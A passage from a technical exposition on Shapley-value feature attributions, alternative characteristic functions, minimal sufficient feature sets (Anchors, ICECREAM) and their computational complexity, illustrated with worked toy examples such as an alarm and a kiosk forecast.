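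Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that an irrelevant feature can have the highest score for any number of features greater than or equal to four. Their construction amounts to adding more sensors to the alarm.

### A new characteristic function

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". They suspected that the formula goes wrong by counting every coalition, including sets of features that shouldn't affect an explanation. This would be a fault of the solution concept, which sets each coalition's weight.

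Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached a different diagnosis in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* by comparing feature importance with voting. They treat a set of fixed features as a coalition of voters that wins if it is sufficient for the prediction. A feature is critical if adding it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Several power indices from game theory measure how often a voter is critical, and one of them, the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, is the Shapley value of the voting game. So one could keep the Shapley value and change only the characteristic function.

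Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, did this and attributed the known failures solely to the characteristic functions used in earlier work. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2023 papers used "Shapley values for explainability" to mean the Shapley formula applied to the model's average output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had also considered that another definition might respect relevance, but expected it to be hard to compute.

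The new functions depend on whether an output is similar to the actual one. A classifier's output is similar if it is the same class, and a numerical output is similar if it is within a chosen tolerance.

| Function | Value of coalition S |
|---|---|
| v_s | Share of inputs matching S that give a similar output |
| v_a | 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0 |
| v_c | 1 if changing only features in S can make the output dissimilar, otherwise 0 |
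| v_n | 1 if S is not sufficient, otherwise 0 |

In the alarm, v_a is 1 only for the set of three sensors and the full set. The last of the three sensors to join makes the coalition sufficient, so each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/3 and feature 1 has 0. Under v_c, the first sensor to join raises the value from 0 to 1, and the scores are the same. Létoffé and colleagues prove that v_a and v_c always give the same Shapley values, and they present the general theorem behind this result as new. This equality also follows from v_c being the dual game of v_a, since a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. The scores under v_n are the negatives of those under v_a.

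The function v_s doesn't help here. For the alarm, v_s is the share of inputs that keep the alarm silent, which is one minus the share that make it ring. All the scores change sign but keep their size, so the irrelevant feature still has the largest score in absolute value.

All four functions work for classes that have no numerical values, such as "cat" and "dog". Renaming or renumbering the classes also doesn't change the scores, as long as no other class becomes the same as the predicted one. But only v_a, v_c and v_n give a feature a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant, which is the property that matters most to Létoffé and colleagues.

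The proof for v_a uses the fact that fixing more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient. Every marginal contribution is therefore 0 or 1, so contributions can't cancel. A relevant feature contributes 1 when it completes a minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always contributes 0.

In the example where feature 1 selects which feature to copy, feature 1's score rises from 0 to 1/6, while feature 2 gets 2/3 and feature 3 gets 1/6. Other power indices divide the credit differently, so the new characteristic function does not determine which solution concept to use. The Banzhaf value gives 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, and the Deegan–Packel index, which shares credit equally within each minimal winning coalition, gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

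Using v_a also makes the scores harder to compute. For a family of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees, algorithms can compute the usual Shapley values in polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues show that computing the scores under v_a is NP-hard for this family, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them for every circuit in it unless P = NP.

### Tests of the new scores

Because v_a takes so much computation, Létoffé and colleagues first tested v_s, using all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees with more than two classes. They gave SHAP a yes-or-no version of each tree, which reports only whether an output is similar to the one being explained. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times with the original trees and never with the modified ones. The trees came from the group's earlier counterexamples, so these results are weak evidence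 about ordinary models. For a two-class model such as the alarm, the modification would change at most the signs of the scores.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores under v_a. It draws random orders in which features join a coalition and records which feature makes each coalition sufficient. To save time, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases. A set passes if every sampled case that shares its values also has a similar output.

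They compared the five highest-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their measure of overlap ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top ranks. Average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and 0.00 for MNIST. On MNIST, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281.

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of these tests. The tests directly show that the two tools disagree, but concluding that SHAP is at fault requires accepting relevance as the standard. Using a sample also weakens the guarantee, because a reading that occurs only once in the sample counts as sufficient by itself unless users choose to treat nearby values as equal. Conditional averages estimated from data have the same problem.

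### Does relevance match what people mean by importance?

If someone asks why the alarm is silent, "no sensor has detected movement" is a good answer, and "the alarm is switched on" is a strange one. Relevance fits this question well. The usual Shapley values instead measure how far each fact moves the expected output. Learning that the alarm is on doubles the chance that it rings, from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score of feature 1 reflects this increase, even though the alarm is silent.

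Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because feature 1 plays no role in producing the output 0 or in changing it. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. But that statement rests on the dummy axiom, which doesn't apply to feature 1, because adding it changes the value of seven of the eight coalitions it can join. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore show that a popular description of Shapley values is easy to misread, but not that the calculation violates the Shapley axioms.

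The two also appeal to Occam's razor. Any sufficient set that contains an irrelevant feature also contains a smaller sufficient set without it, so there is no reason to mention the feature. This is convincing if an explanation should be a rule that guarantees the output, but a defender of the usual scores would dispute that premise.

A more practical problem is that v_a does not measure how much a feature contributes. Suppose we apply it to the kiosk forecast and count only days that can occur. The forecast is certain once we know the holiday and either temperature column, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The holiday scores 2/3 and each temperature column 1/6, because no other feature can replace the holiday. Yet the temperature accounts for 6 of the 10 extra crates.

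Sufficiency is also all or nothing, so a set that guarantees the prediction for all but one of a million matching inputs has a v_a of 0. In the theoretical version, that exception could even be an impossible input.

For numerical outputs, the result depends on the tolerance. The main example in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* is a model with two binary features. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1. The instance to explain has both features equal to 1. Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees the output of 1, but the usual Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

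Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 and report that only feature 1 is relevant. But under their definition, that tolerance makes an output of 3/2 similar to an output of 1, so fixing feature 2 is also sufficient. Each feature would then score 1/2 under v_a. Their result holds for any tolerance just below 0.5, so a tiny change in the tolerance can move a feature's score from 0 to 1/2.

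The example does show a weakness of averages. If the two outputs for feature 1 = 0 are 1 − 6a and 1 + 2a, the usual scores are 0 for feature 1 and a for feature 2. Changing a can give feature 2 any score without changing the outputs for inputs where feature 1 is 1.

Marques-Silva and colleagues address the possible objection that such models are artificial by describing a model with continuous inputs and outputs. One feature again determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while the other feature's is 0.5. The problem therefore isn't limited to models with a few possible outputs, although they built this model by hand too, and its output jumps abruptly at certain values.

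### A score for an unused feature

In another example, a change of solution concept removes the misleading score. *Beyond Shapley Values* considers the model f = X1 + X2, which doesn't use a third feature, X3. All three features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X2 is independent of the other two, but X1 and X3 are correlated. The value of a coalition is the share of the output's variance that its features explain, using the conditional average. If the correlation is 0.9, the results are:

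| Feature | Alone | By removal | Shapley value | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| X3 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives a fifth of the total to a feature that the model never uses. To avoid this, Herin and colleagues introduced proportional marginal effects in 2024, based on an older solution concept called the proportional value. When two players divide a total, the Shapley value gives each player what it is worth alone plus half of any surplus, whereas the proportional value divides the whole total in proportion to what each player is worth alone. For larger groups, the proportional value is calculated from the values for smaller coalitions.

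Herin and colleagues apply this rule to the dual game, where X3 is worth 0 by itself because removing it loses nothing. In this example, this has the same effect as averaging only over orders in which X3 joins last, so X1 and X2 add 0.5 each and X3 adds nothing.

Using the dual game is essential because proportional values, unlike Shapley values, can differ between a game and its dual. The proportional rule gives about 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22 when applied to the original coalition values, so X3 would get even more than its Shapley value.

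*Beyond Shapley Values* reports that, in studies on real datasets, proportional marginal effects measured importance more accurately than Shapley values when features were highly correlated. But the overview also notes that attributions have no ground truth, which limits what such comparisons can establish.

X3 explains 40.5% of the variance by itself, but removing it loses nothing. Which of these coalition values measures its importance depends on the decision at hand, as with the kiosk's data sources. The proportional marginal effects give X3 zero, which matches its value by removal. But they give X1 half of the total, although removing X1 loses only 9.5% of the variance because X3 can largely replace it.

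### Repairs at either step

The fix in the alarm example changed the characteristic function, and the fix in the example with the unused feature changed the solution concept. But each problem can also be fixed by changing the other one.

For the alarm, we could keep the average output and count only orders in which feature 1 joins last. Feature 1 would then score 0 and each sensor −1/16. This fix is less attractive than v_a because we have to know in advance which feature is irrelevant, but it shows that the characteristic function can't be solely to blame. For the unused feature, we could keep the Shapley value and replace the conditional average with the marginal average. X3 would then add nothing to any coalition, and the Shapley values would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. So if changing one step fixes the scores, that doesn't prove the fault was in that step.

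A more informative question is whether the coalition values still contain the answer. They do for the alarm, because the share of inputs that make it ring is 0 when all three sensors are known, so the sensors must be sufficient. Coalition values show whether features are sufficient in any model with outputs 0 and 1, because the average over matching inputs can equal the actual output only if every matching input gives that output. The Shapley value loses this information by averaging over coalitions.

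When there are more than two possible outputs, the average can lose information. If a set of features leaves the outputs 0 and 2 equally likely, the average is 1, the same as if the output were certain to be 1. No solution concept can recover the difference from the average, so here the characteristic function has to change.

Even when the coalition values show which features are relevant, one has to look at the right values. In the alarm example, feature 1 is irrelevant but looks most important when features are scored alone, because it changes the chance of ringing by 3/16 and each sensor changes it by only 1/16. When features are scored by removal, feature 1 scores 0 and each sensor scores −1/2. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 by removal, because changing it alone can never change the prediction. But a relevant feature can also score 0. In the example where feature 1 selects which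 feature to copy, removing either feature 1 or feature 3 changes nothing, and only removing both shows that they matter, by lowering the expected output from 1 to 3/4.

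## How can the important groups be found among so many?

A model with three features has three pairs to check when looking for features that matter only together, such as features 1 and 3 in the copying example. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,048,576 coalitions in all. Ranking coalitions by value alone would favour the full set, so a useful search has to weigh value against size to find a few features that account for most of the output.

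### Small sets with a large value

The strictest way to make this trade is to insist on a guarantee and then minimize the size:

minimize |S| subject to f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every possible z

Here z denotes the values of the features outside S. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set a prime implicant, and this objective selects the smallest one. For the silent alarm, that is the set of three sensors.

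Since such a guarantee is all or nothing, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, ask only for a high probability:

minimize |S| subject to P[ f(x_S, Z) = f(x) ] ≥ δ

Z is a random draw of the hidden features, and δ is a probability threshold such as 0.95. If the output is always 0 or 1, the probability that it stays the same under this draw equals 1 − |v(N) − v(S)|. A set S therefore qualifies exactly when v(S) is within 1 − δ of v(N), so finding such sets requires a characteristic function but no solution concept.

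One can also fix the size and look for the best value:

minimize (v(N) − v(S))² subject to |S| ≤ k

Wäldchen and colleagues used this version for the coalition search in Connect Four. The goal is the value closest to v(N), because a coalition can be worth more than the full set. Suppose rain lowers the kiosk's forecast by 3 crates on a hot holiday. The temperature and the holiday are together worth 10 crates, but the full set is worth 7, so an explanation without the rain would overstate the forecast.

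As the earlier example with outputs of 0 and 2 showed, an average can match the actual output by coincidence. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, avoid this by averaging the squared error:

D(S) = E[ ½ (f(x) − f(x_S, Z))² ]

This quantity, the distortion, is half the sum of (v(N) − v(S))² and the variance of the output when only S is known. In the example, the squared difference is 0 and the variance is 1, so the distortion is 0.5. The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. The name comes from data compression, where allowing some error makes a shorter description possible.

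An image has too many sets of pixels to try one by one. Macdonald and colleagues give each pixel a degree of membership s_i between 0 and 1 and mix its actual value with random noise in that proportion. They then use gradient descent to minimize D(s) + λ × (sum of all s_i), where a larger λ favours smaller sets. To avoid sampling, they estimate the mean and variance of the output by passing a normal distribution through the network layer by layer.

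They tested the method on handwritten digits and colour photographs, using 50 images of each kind. Starting from a random image, they restored the original pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier's output returned to its original value. On the digits, the output returned fastest with their method. On the photographs, their method was ahead for the first pixels restored, but other methods did better after more pixels had been restored. In one picture of a "6", it marked an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8.

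This test measures almost the same thing the method optimizes. Such searches can also produce misleading masks, such as the bird's head in the earlier example. Fractional membership causes another problem. In Connect Four, the fractional colours almost always led the network to the right move, but keeping only the k highest-scoring pieces sometimes led to a different move.

### Rules instead of sets

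Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, present sufficient sets as if-then rules. A rule for the kiosk might be "if it is a holiday and warmer than 28 °C, the forecast is high". Its precision is the probability that the model gives the same output for a random variation of the case that still satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies. With A for the rule, the objective is

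maximize coverage(A) subject to precision(A) ≥ 1 − ε

Precision works like a raw coalition value, but coverage adds information that v(S) doesn't contain. A rule's condition can be a range, such as "education up to high school" in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), so people can apply the rule to other cases. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people given such rules predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none.

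Calculating coverage for text often takes a lot of computation, and there may be no collection of other texts to measure it on. *A Sea of Words* (2022) explains that the standard software therefore minimizes the number of conditions, with ε set to 0.05, since shorter rules tend to cover more cases.

The search is greedy. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each available condition, and estimates each candidate's precision from random samples. If no candidate is precise enough, it keeps the best one and adds another condition. *MAnchors* (2025), which describes these steps, speeds up the search by storing and reusing rules.

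Greedy searches can miss the smallest set. Suppose temperature and humidity each account for 5 of 10 extra crates, and a weather app's comfort rating roughly summarizes the two. The rating is worth 6 crates alone and 8 with either of the others. A greedy search for all 10 crates picks the rating first and ends up with all three features, although temperature and humidity would be enough.

### ICECREAM

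Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score groups directly and search them without a greedy shortcut. The acronym stands for "Identifying Coalition-based Explanations for Common and Rare Events in Any Model" and has nothing to do with the kiosk. They set three requirements for the score:

- The score of a group should not simply be the sum of its members' scores.
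- If an outcome requires both a rare event and a common one, the rare event should score higher.
- An effect should score zero as an explanation of its cause.

The third requirement is why they use causal interventions. The score compares how uncertain the outcome y is when nothing is fixed with how uncertain it is after an intervention on the group:

score(S) = 1 − log P(y | do(S)) / log P(y)

The empty set scores 0, and a set that guarantees the outcome scores 1. The score is a rescaled coalition value. It equals v(S)/v(N) when v(S) is log P(y | do(S)) − log P(y), because the outcome is certain once everything is fixed. ICECREAM therefore defines a group's importance by a characteristic function and does not divide that importance among the group's members.

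Their main example is a system that fails only if both of its components have an error. Component 1 has an error 10% of the time and component 2 has one 80% of the time, independently, so the system fails with probability 0.08. If it fails, the scores are

score(1) = 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.08 ≈ 0.91

score(2) = 1 − log 0.1 / log 0.08 ≈ 0.09

Component 1 gets most of the credit because its error is the rare one. The table gives the rounded scores for all four situations:

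| Component 1 | Component 2 | System | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| error | error | fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| no error | no error | works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no error | error | works | 1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| error | no error | works | −18.3 | 1 | 1 |

When the system fails, the two scores add up to the score of the pair, because the probability of failure is the product of 0.1 and 0.8 and logarithms turn products into sums. The other three rows show that scores don't add in general. When neither component has an error, for example, each one fully explains why the system works, and so does the pair.

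The logarithm isn't necessary for the second requirement. With ordinary probabilities, the coalition values in the case of failure would be 0.72 for component 1 and 0.02 for component 2, which ranks the components in the same order. The logarithm also makes negative scores hard to interpret. An error in component 1 lowers the chance that the system works from 0.92 to 0.2, and the score of −18.3 is so extreme mainly because log 0.92 is close to zero.

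Dividing by log P(y) helps with common outcomes. This system works 92% of the time, so a rule with no conditions would already have a precision of 0.92, whereas ICECREAM gives the empty set a score of 0 however common the outcome is.

The algorithm scores all single features, then all pairs, then all groups of three, and so on. It stops at the first size where at least one group reaches a chosen threshold, and returns every group of that size that reaches it. Larger groups can also be minimal sufficient sets, but the algorithm stops before scoring them.

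Oesterle and colleagues first tried the method on CorrAL, an artificial dataset designed to defeat greedy feature selection. The outcome is true if A0 and A1 are both true or if B0 and B1 are both true. A fifth feature is random, and a sixth matches the outcome in 75% of the 160 cases without influencing it. ICECREAM never included either of these in a smallest full explanation.

They then explained a random forest that classifies loan applications as high or low risk from 21 features. With a threshold of 0.9998 and a limit of four features per group, ICECREAM found at least one group for 426 of 1,000 applications. For one application with a high predicted risk, it returned age group, housing and job status. With these three fixed, the prediction stayed almost perfectly stable while the other 18 features took random values. SHAP ranked credit purpose, housing and personal status highest and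 job status tenth. When features were fixed in order of their SHAP scores, five were needed to keep the prediction stable.

Over all 426 applications, however, fixing the features with the highest SHAP scores kept the predictions about as stable as fixing ICECREAM's groups. The advantage of the groups was in showing how many features were enough, which a ranking doesn't do. The features in these groups almost completely determined the prediction, but on average they received only 53% of the SHAP total. The search for groups took about six hours, compared with five minutes for SHAP.

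The last experiment simulated a cloud application with ten services. A service could fail by itself or because enough of the services it relied on had failed. Out of 10 million simulated runs, 15,373 ended in an error at the final service, and each method had to find the original errors that caused it. The competing methods included Shapley-based scores, with cutoffs that Oesterle and colleagues tuned for the best results. Two errors were responsible in 14,009 of the runs, and most methods found both every time. In the other 1,364 runs, where three or more errors were responsible, only ICECREAM stayed close to 100% accuracy.

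This is good evidence that scores for single causes can fail when several causes act together. But the test was a simulation with a known causal structure, and the structure of a real system may not be known. In this test, ICECREAM took about an hour, while computing the competing methods' scores took about two days on ten rented servers. ICECREAM's formula doesn't apply to continuous outcomes, and its search becomes very slow if no small group reaches the threshold.

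### How hard is the search?

One loan application has 7,546 groups of one to four features, and would have about two million groups without the limit of four. The theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth for every model.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that finding a smallest sufficient set with an exact guarantee is NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and simple neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. The probabilistic version is even harder. In their complexity paper, Wäldchen and colleagues attribute this both to the number of sets to check and to the difficulty of checking even one exactly, which requires counting how many combinations of hidden values preserve the output.

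Sampling largely solves the second difficulty. A test that uses 220 random draws can distinguish a probability of at least 0.95 from one below 0.85 correctly at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the test reduces the error.

The first difficulty remains even if we accept a set that is larger than necessary. The full set of d features is at most d times as large as the smallest sufficient set. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero. So in the worst case, an efficient algorithm can hardly improve on reporting every feature. Macdonald and colleagues point out that these hard cases arise even in neural networks of constant depth.

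The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is satisfied or if every input on a long extra list is 1. In the case to explain, all inputs are 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, fixing a fairly small set of inputs will satisfy it almost every time. Otherwise, one has to fix nearly the whole list to keep the output at 1 with the required probability. Anyone with an algorithm that finds even a roughly smallest set could therefore use it to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

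Coalition values therefore lose their computational advantage over Shapley values when the task is to *find* the group. Sampling can often approximate Shapley values efficiently, but no comparable method exists for smallest sufficient sets unless P = NP. Wäldchen and colleagues later cited such hardness results as a reason to train Merlin–Arthur classifiers.

However, these results describe the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people regularly solve NP-hard problems in practice, and models that matter to users may be much easier than the ones in the proof.

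### Guaranteed sets for neural networks

Finding a minimal sufficient set takes far fewer checks than finding the smallest one. A deletion search starts with all the features and removes each in turn, putting it back if the remaining set is no longer sufficient. For 20 features, this takes 20 checks.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features. Suppose the kiosk opens on every holiday and on every day that is both warm and dry. On a warm, dry holiday, an algorithm that tries to drop the holiday first ends up with warm and dry. If it tries to drop warm first, it ends up with the holiday alone, which is a smaller set.

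Deletion works because adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. In the probabilistic version, it can. The alarm is silent for 13 of its 16 possible inputs, so the empty set is already sufficient at a threshold of 0.8. But a deletion search starting from all four features would drop the on/off switch and then return the three sensors, because dropping any one of them lowers the probability to 0.75.

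For a neural network, even one check of an exact guarantee is NP-complete. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes these checks faster. It counts a set of features as sufficient if fixing them preserves the predicted class for all values of the other features within a chosen distance of the actual input. In its small example, the input is (0, 1, 1), and features 2 and 3 are fixed while feature 1 can take any value from 0 to 1. The predicted class then scores between 46 and 55 and the other class between 15 and 22, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

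To save time, the method merges neurons that behave similarly and keeps track of the largest error this could cause. The smaller network produces a range of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the set is sufficient for both the smaller network and the original. If not, the check is inconclusive, so the method repeats it on a slightly larger network. The sets shrink as the network grows, until they are minimal for the original network. Users can stop earlier and still have a set that is guaranteed to be sufficient.

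Bassan and colleagues report much smaller sets and much shorter running times than earlier methods with guarantees. In their experiments, most of the sets that heuristic methods returned were not sufficient. That is a serious weakness if someone needs certainty, though a single unusual input can be enough to make a set insufficient.

The guarantee depends on the chosen distance, and at a distance of zero even the empty set would pass. It also covers combinations of inputs that may never occur. For example, if the kiosk's model adds up both temperature columns, the check would let the Fahrenheit reading vary while the Celsius reading stays fixed, and so might require both columns.

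### When several groups are equally good

The duplicate example has two smallest sufficient sets, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A report listing only {1, 3} would be correct but would hide the redundancy, and the kiosk owner might conclude that losing the Celsius column would ruin the forecast.

This is common in practice. The 426 loan applications had 1,803 smallest groups between them, or about four each. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that checking a decision for bias can require all the sufficient sets, and that some algorithms miss a few of them. In the copying example, the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and such an algorithm may return only {1, 2}. If feature 1 were a protected attribute such as sex, the missing set, {2, 3}, would have shown that the decision didn't depend on it.

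A single set can also be a poor guide to what to change. In CorrAL, when all the features are false, any pair with one A and one B is sufficient to guarantee a false outcome. Oesterle and colleagues suggest looking for useful changes among the members of such a set. But making A0 and B0 true leaves the outcome false, because A1 and B1 are still false. Making A0 and A1 true changes it, although the two don't form a sufficient set.

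There can be exponentially many smallest sets, so reporting all of them may be impractical. If a model needed ten pieces of information and each came in two identical columns, there would be 1,024 smallest sets. A logical formula can be much shorter than the full list. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* combines all the sufficient sets into a formula it calls the complete reason, which for the kiosk would be "the holiday and either temperature column". For classifiers expressed as certain logical circuits, an algorithm can compute this formula in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sets there are. Converting a large neural network into such a circuit may not be feasible.

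Another option is to report only the features that all the sufficient sets share. A feature is in every sufficient set exactly when hiding it alone makes the output uncertain, so the shared features are the ones that no others can replace. However, they can leave out most of what determines the output. In the kiosk example, the only shared feature is the holiday, which is worth 4 of the 10 crates, and the four pairs in CorrAL have no feature in common.

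A value-against-size curve avoids choosing a threshold. For each size, it gives the highest value that any group of that size reaches:

| Number of features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate example | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Additive twin | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The curves differ although both games have the Shapley values (3, 3, 4). In the duplicate example, the flat end shows that one feature is unnecessary once the right two are known. The curve doesn't show which features these are, so each point also needs its groups: feature 1 or 2 at size one, and either of them with feature 3 at size two. (If some features lower the output, the curve should show the smallest distance from v(N) instead of the highest value.)

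The best group of a given size doesn't always contain the best smaller group. In the weather example, the comfort rating is the best single feature but isn't part of the best pair, so no ranking of the features could produce the curve. Computing the curve exactly is as hard as finding the smallest sets. An approximate curve is still informative because the best group of each size has at least the value of any group found at that size, so the true curve is never lower than the approximation.

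## What do individual scores offer that coalition values do not?

A value-against-size curve takes time to read, and every forecast has its own. With twenty features, one curve refers to at least twenty groups, and the groups can change from one forecast to the next. Shapley values always give each feature one number. The kiosk owner can rank these numbers, follow the holiday's score from day to day, or average the scores over a summer.

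### A breakdown that adds up

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, the 2016 forerunner of SHAP, used this regularity to design a plot. Each feature gets a bar as long as its score. The bars start at the average output and end at the model's actual output, with red bars raising the prediction and blue bars lowering it. The paper also placed many of these plots side by side for a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, which suggested that many people had reported a joint income. A separate list of important groups for each person would have made this pattern harder to see.

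The bars end at the right place only because of efficiency. A medical example from Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, shows what can happen without it. QCancer, an algorithm that predicts cancer risk, gives a fictitious 65-year-old woman a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. The researchers reset one feature at a time to the value of a healthy 40-year-old and recorded how far the risk fell:

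| Feature reset | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 |
| Age | 28.7 |
| Indigestion | 22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | 17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 |

These values by removal are correct, but they add up to about 111 points, more than three times the patient's whole risk of 31.9%, so she can't read them as parts of it. They make just as short a list as Shapley values, so brevity alone isn't a reason to use a solution concept, but efficiency is if someone wants a breakdown.

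Shapley values also include a share of every interaction. In the three-way game, where all three features are needed for a value of 6, each feature is worth 0 alone, so single-feature values would suggest that no feature matters. Each feature's Shapley value is 2, which shows that the features matter, but not that they matter only together.

Finally, the uniqueness theorem means that two analysts who accept the axioms and agree on v must report the same scores, so neither can pick whichever rule makes a model look best. Lundberg and Lee claimed in 2017 that three conditions were enough for uniqueness, because consistency already implied symmetry. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis from Amsterdam, shows that it doesn't. For example, if the kiosk's features always join in the order 1, 2, 3, the scores are (6, 0, 4). They add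 up to 10, and a feature's score can't fall if its marginal contributions stay the same or rise, but the two temperature columns get different scores. Van Batenburg gives a full proof that uniqueness holds when symmetry is an explicit condition.

### The closest additive game

Shapley values also have a justification that doesn't mention fairness. Suppose we want to replace the characteristic function with an additive game, in which every coalition is worth the sum of its members' scores. The Shapley values are the scores that

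minimize the sum, over all S except the empty and full sets, of w(S) × [ v(S) − sum of φ(i) over i in S ]²

subject to the sum of all φ(i) being v(N)

with the weights

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

The formula for w(S) would give the empty set and the full set infinite weight, so the approximation has to be exact for both.

With three features, every other coalition has a weight of 1/3. The scores (3, 3, 4) then approximate the duplicate example as follows:

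| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of scores | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Error | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The weighted squared error is 4 × 9 × 1/3 = 12. The scores (6, 0, 4) would be exact for more coalitions but off by 6 for two others, giving an error of 24.

Efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to 10, makes the approximation worse. Without it, the best fit is (4.2, 4.2, 5.2), and the weighted squared error falls from 12 to 4.8. But these scores add up to 13.6 crates, so the owner would no longer have a breakdown of the 10 crates.

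Which approximation is best also depends on the coalitions' weights. With twenty features, a coalition of one or nineteen features has a weight of 0.05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. There are many more coalitions of ten, but together they have only about a fifth of the total weight of the single features. The Shapley values are therefore not designed to be accurate for medium-sized groups. Equal weights for all coalitions, with no constraints, would give the Banzhaf values.

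The choice of weights can matter. LIME also explains a prediction by fitting a linear approximation to the model's outputs on variations of the case, but its designers chose the weights heuristically. When *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* compared the two sets of weights on a decision tree with ten features, some features' estimated effects changed direction.

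Individual scores lose little information when a game is nearly additive. The sum of a group's scores differs from the group's value only because of interactions between members and outsiders. If the absolute values of all interaction dividends add up to 1 crate, this difference is at most 1 crate for any group. A model that mostly adds up unrelated features will give a nearly additive game.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether we are in that situation, so the error should be reported with them. The duplicate example would be reported as "(3, 3, 4), with group values up to 3 crates off", and the additive example with the same scores as "(3, 3, 4), exact for all groups". The largest error is a single number, so it is easier to read than a Shapley residual for every feature. Finding it exactly requires all the coalition values, but an analyst can estimate the typical error from a random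 sample of coalitions.

### What the scores cost

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires every coalition value, but sampling makes the computation manageable. The simplest method averages each feature's marginal contributions over random orders of joining. For twenty features, 100 orders take about 2,000 evaluations of v instead of more than a million.

Averaging each order with its reverse improves the estimate. In the kiosk example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (6, 0, 4) and its reverse gives (0, 6, 4), which average to (3, 3, 4). This average is exact for every game whose interactions involve at most two features, because each member of a pair joins after the other in one of the two orders. Games with larger interactions require more samples.

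Another approach, KernelSHAP, solves the least-squares problem on a sample of coalitions. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that sampling each coalition together with its complement made it converge about ten times faster.

Decision trees and collections of them don't need sampling, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact scores in polynomial time. A system that has only milliseconds, such as one checking card payments for fraud, can use a neural network trained in advance to output the scores in one step. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* that such networks mostly identified the same top features as a long KernelSHAP calculation, though less reliably for some characteristic functions.

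A coalition value takes one evaluation of v, so it requires much less computation when someone already has a group in mind. Evaluating all twenty single features and all 190 pairs takes 210 evaluations, about a tenth of the 2,000 above. But these values don't reflect interactions among three or more features, and the number of evaluations grows quickly with the size of the groups. Shapley values require less computation for an overview that accounts for interactions of every size.

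### Testing scores with coalition values

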